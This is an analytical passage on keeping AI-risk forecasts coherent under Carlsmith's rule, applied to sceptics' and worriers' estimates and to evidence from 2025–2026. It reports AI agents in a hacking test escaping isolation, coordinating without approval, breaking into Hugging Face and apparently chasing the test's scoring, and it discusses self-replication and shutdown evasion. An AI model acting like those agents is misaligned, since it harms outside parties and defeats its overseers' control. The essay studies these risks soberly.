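A coherent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If the average were higher, she would already have a reason to raise her estimate. Suppose her estimate is now p and she gives a probability r to its ever reaching some higher value q. Imagine that she stops forecasting the moment it does. With probability r she stops at q or above, and otherwise she ends somewhere at or above zero. The average is then at least r × q, and it has to equal p, so

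r × q ≤ p, and therefore r ≤ p ÷ q.

A forecaster can give at most a 50% chance to her estimate ever doubling and a 10% chance to its ever growing tenfold. If she sees a 10% chance that she will one day put the risk at 10%, she must put it at 1% or more now. If she now puts it at one in a million, she can give at most a 1 in 100,000 chance to ever raising it to 10%.

Rosenberg and colleagues enforced the same rule one question at a time. A participant's answers are impossible if P(C) × P(U if C) is greater than P(U), so the researchers asked anyone who gave such answers to revise them. Only 6 of 647 sets of forecasts remained impossible, and the researchers discarded those.

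Under this rule, anyone with a very low estimate must be very confident of never raising it by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith applies the rule to Thorstad, who had put the risk at 1 in 5 million and later called even that too generous. Someone who holds that estimate must be 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. Grilo's estimate of 0.004% for extinction from a malfunctioning AI leaves at most a 1 in 2,500 chance of his ever reaching 10%. For his war prior, the chance of ever reaching 10⁻⁴ for a given year is at most 1 in 1.6 billion. That limit is the reciprocal of the Bayes factor from the first section, because a person who holds the low estimate must consider evidence strong enough to multiply it by 1.6 billion to be about that rare.

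One sceptic in the collaboration discovered the rule during a call. The sceptic had put the risk at 1 in 100 million, but saw about a 50% chance of changing that number within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and then thought, "maybe that means my forecast is too low." The sceptic raised the estimate tenfold, and later tenfold again, to one in a million, with "very little in the way of logic". The rule shows that the first number was too low, but how much to raise it depends on how far the sceptic expected to move. If the 50% chance was of reaching one in a million, the estimate should already have been at least 1 in 2 million.

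A reader of Carlsmith's essay noticed that the limit doesn't work the same way for falling estimates. Someone at 10% can give a 60% chance to dropping to 5%, as long as the other 40% takes her up to 17.5%, because

(0.6 × 5%) + (0.4 × 17.5%) = 10%.

A person's estimate of a risk can be more likely than not to halve at some point, but not to double. A fall in the risk is a rise in the chance of safety, so the rule applies to that chance. The probability of ever falling from p to q is at most (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q), which is about 95% for a fall from 10% to 5%. A worrier at 25% can coherently think that she will probably end up reassured, but a sceptic at 0.1% can't coherently think that she will probably end up worried. The limit on falls is strict only for people who are nearly certain of disaster. Someone at 99.99% can allow at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

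Nothing in the rule forbids an update whose direction is predictable. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would then put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her estimate today should be 42%. She will probably go up by 8 points, but she might come down by 32, and the two balance. (OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so anyone who held these numbers can now apply them.)

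A sceptic may even expect to become more worried before she becomes less so. Carlsmith's friend Katja Grace compares this with a boat trip. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill. The risk of death starts at 8% and rises to 10% once the boat passes the place where there would have been a sign if there were no waterfall. The median sceptic in the collaboration was in a similar position. She put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90% and the risk that depends on it at 0.12%, so becoming certain that powerful AI is coming would raise her estimate of the risk only to 0.13%. A sceptic with these numbers who jumps to 5% after seeing an impressive model must have learned something besides the fact that AI is improving, or must have started with too low a number.

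Carlsmith admits to the second mistake. When he published his estimate of 5% in 2021, he gave a 65% chance that the advanced systems he feared would arrive. Together, these figures implied a risk of only about 8% once the systems existed, but when he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify.

People who expect to be more afraid later should not always raise their estimates now. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on board, and she should ignore that expected change. The rule covers only changes of mind that a person would endorse, so she has to judge whether she will think more clearly near the danger or far from it. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have more information. He also warns against defending an old number just to look consistent. If the old number was careless, it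 is sensible to admit that and change it, however large the change.

### What has happened since 2023

GPT-4 was the newest large model when the collaboration took place. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. This is at least a 270-fold increase in about three years.

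By their own account, the sceptics should hardly react to this. Both groups had thought it likely that AI would write 10,000 lines of code without a bug by 2030. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% whether or not that happened, while the worriers' was 25% if it did and 16% if it didn't. Completing longer tasks is different from writing bug-free programs, but both are evidence of what AI can do rather than of whether anyone can control it.

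Evidence about self-replication is more relevant to the question that mattered to both groups. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into smaller skills. The best models managed many of these, such as renting computing power and copying model files out of weakly protected systems, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that none of the models they tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but that the skills were improving fast.

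Whether results like these should count as a positive answer depends on what evading shutdown means. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the criteria could describe a system whose other copies restart it automatically, or one that can break into secure private computing clusters and run there. The second would take a team of human engineers, so the two should not be given the same probability or change anyone's estimate by the same amount. Blake had already suspected that testers might report the three abilities based on tests in artificial conditions, and would have given a far lower probability to a model using them unprompted in the real world.

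AI agents run by OpenAI carried out an unprompted attack in the real world from 11 to 13 July 2026. During a test of their hacking abilities, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. On 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them.

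This doesn't match the finding described in the METR question, because the agents didn't show that they could resist being switched off once OpenAI knew what they were doing. It also falls far short of the two escalating disasters, the first of which must kill 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage within three days.

It is much closer to the question about a developer disabling a system that seeks power. The organisers' list of power-seeking behavior includes hacking on a system's own initiative, and the system must have cost at least $10 million to develop. It is unclear whether containing the agents counts as trying to "disable or destroy" the system. If it does, the medians imply an update from about 0.12% to 0.2% for the sceptics and from about 21% to 30% for the worriers, a Bayes factor of about 1.6 in each case. The two sides would agree fairly well about the strength of this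 evidence, but their estimates would still be more than seven bits apart afterwards.

### Three readings of one attack

People might think the attack itself stronger or weaker evidence than that. The probabilities in this table are illustrative and don't come from any survey. They show how three readings would change the final medians of 0.12% and 20%:

| Reading | Chance of such an attack by late 2026 if AI will cause a catastrophe | Chance if it won't | Bayes factor | Sceptic at 0.12% | Worrier at 20% |
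|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.18% | 27% |
| Worried | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.95% | 67% |
| Reassured | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.07% | 13% |

On the sceptical reading, companies run so many agents in hacking tests that one of these tests was likely to have effects outside the test eventually, and almost as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. METR's view that the agents were interested in the scoring somewhat supports this reading, because that motive has more to do with the test than with power over people.

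A worrier would answer that the motive is the problem, because the agents pursued an ordinary goal by breaking into another company and working together in a way nobody had approved. If developers knew how to keep AI systems under control, this should have been rare.

Some worriers in the collaboration held a view similar to the third reading, saying that an early discovery of dangerous abilities would slightly reassure them. The world may be safer if AI systems fail visibly while people can still stop them than if people cannot recover from the first failure. How much safer depends on whether companies and governments act on the warning.

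The number of agents adds little to any of these factors, because seven hundred agents exchanging messages in the same test count as roughly one observation.

The size of the update depends most on the chance of such an attack in a world where AI never causes a catastrophe. To bring the median sceptic up to the worriers' 20%, the attack would need a Bayes factor of about 210. Even if the attack were certain in a world where AI does cause a catastrophe, its chance in a safe world would have to be less than 1 in 200. A chance that low is very hard to defend for an accident during a hacking test, but easier to defend for a system that escaped, hid for months and resisted every attempt to remove it. Kim thought that sort of event would raise the risk at least a hundredfold.

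None of the three readings raises the median sceptic's estimate above 1%, so the events of 2025 and 2026 give sceptics no reason to adopt the worriers' number. The events may still give sceptics a reason to reconsider their own estimates. Someone who in 2023 would have put the chance of an attack like this by 2026 at 1 in 1,000 was wrong about how well companies control their agents, and may have relied on the same belief when estimating such a low risk of extinction.

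In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did.

There seems to be no comparable survey of whether their estimates of extinction changed in 2025 or 2026. The tournament's medians date from 2022 and the collaboration's from 2023, before any of this evidence. A change in the expected date of powerful AI doesn't show whether those estimates changed, because most of the sceptics already thought that it would arrive by 2100 and that humanity would survive it.

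The sceptics' favourite question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament will put extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the worriers gave it 30%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% in 2022, and under Carlsmith's rule a single forecaster with that estimate could allow at most a 7.6% chance of ever reaching 5%. The sceptics' answer is a little below that limit. The worriers' answer is about four times the limit, which amounts to predicting that the superforecasters started too low.
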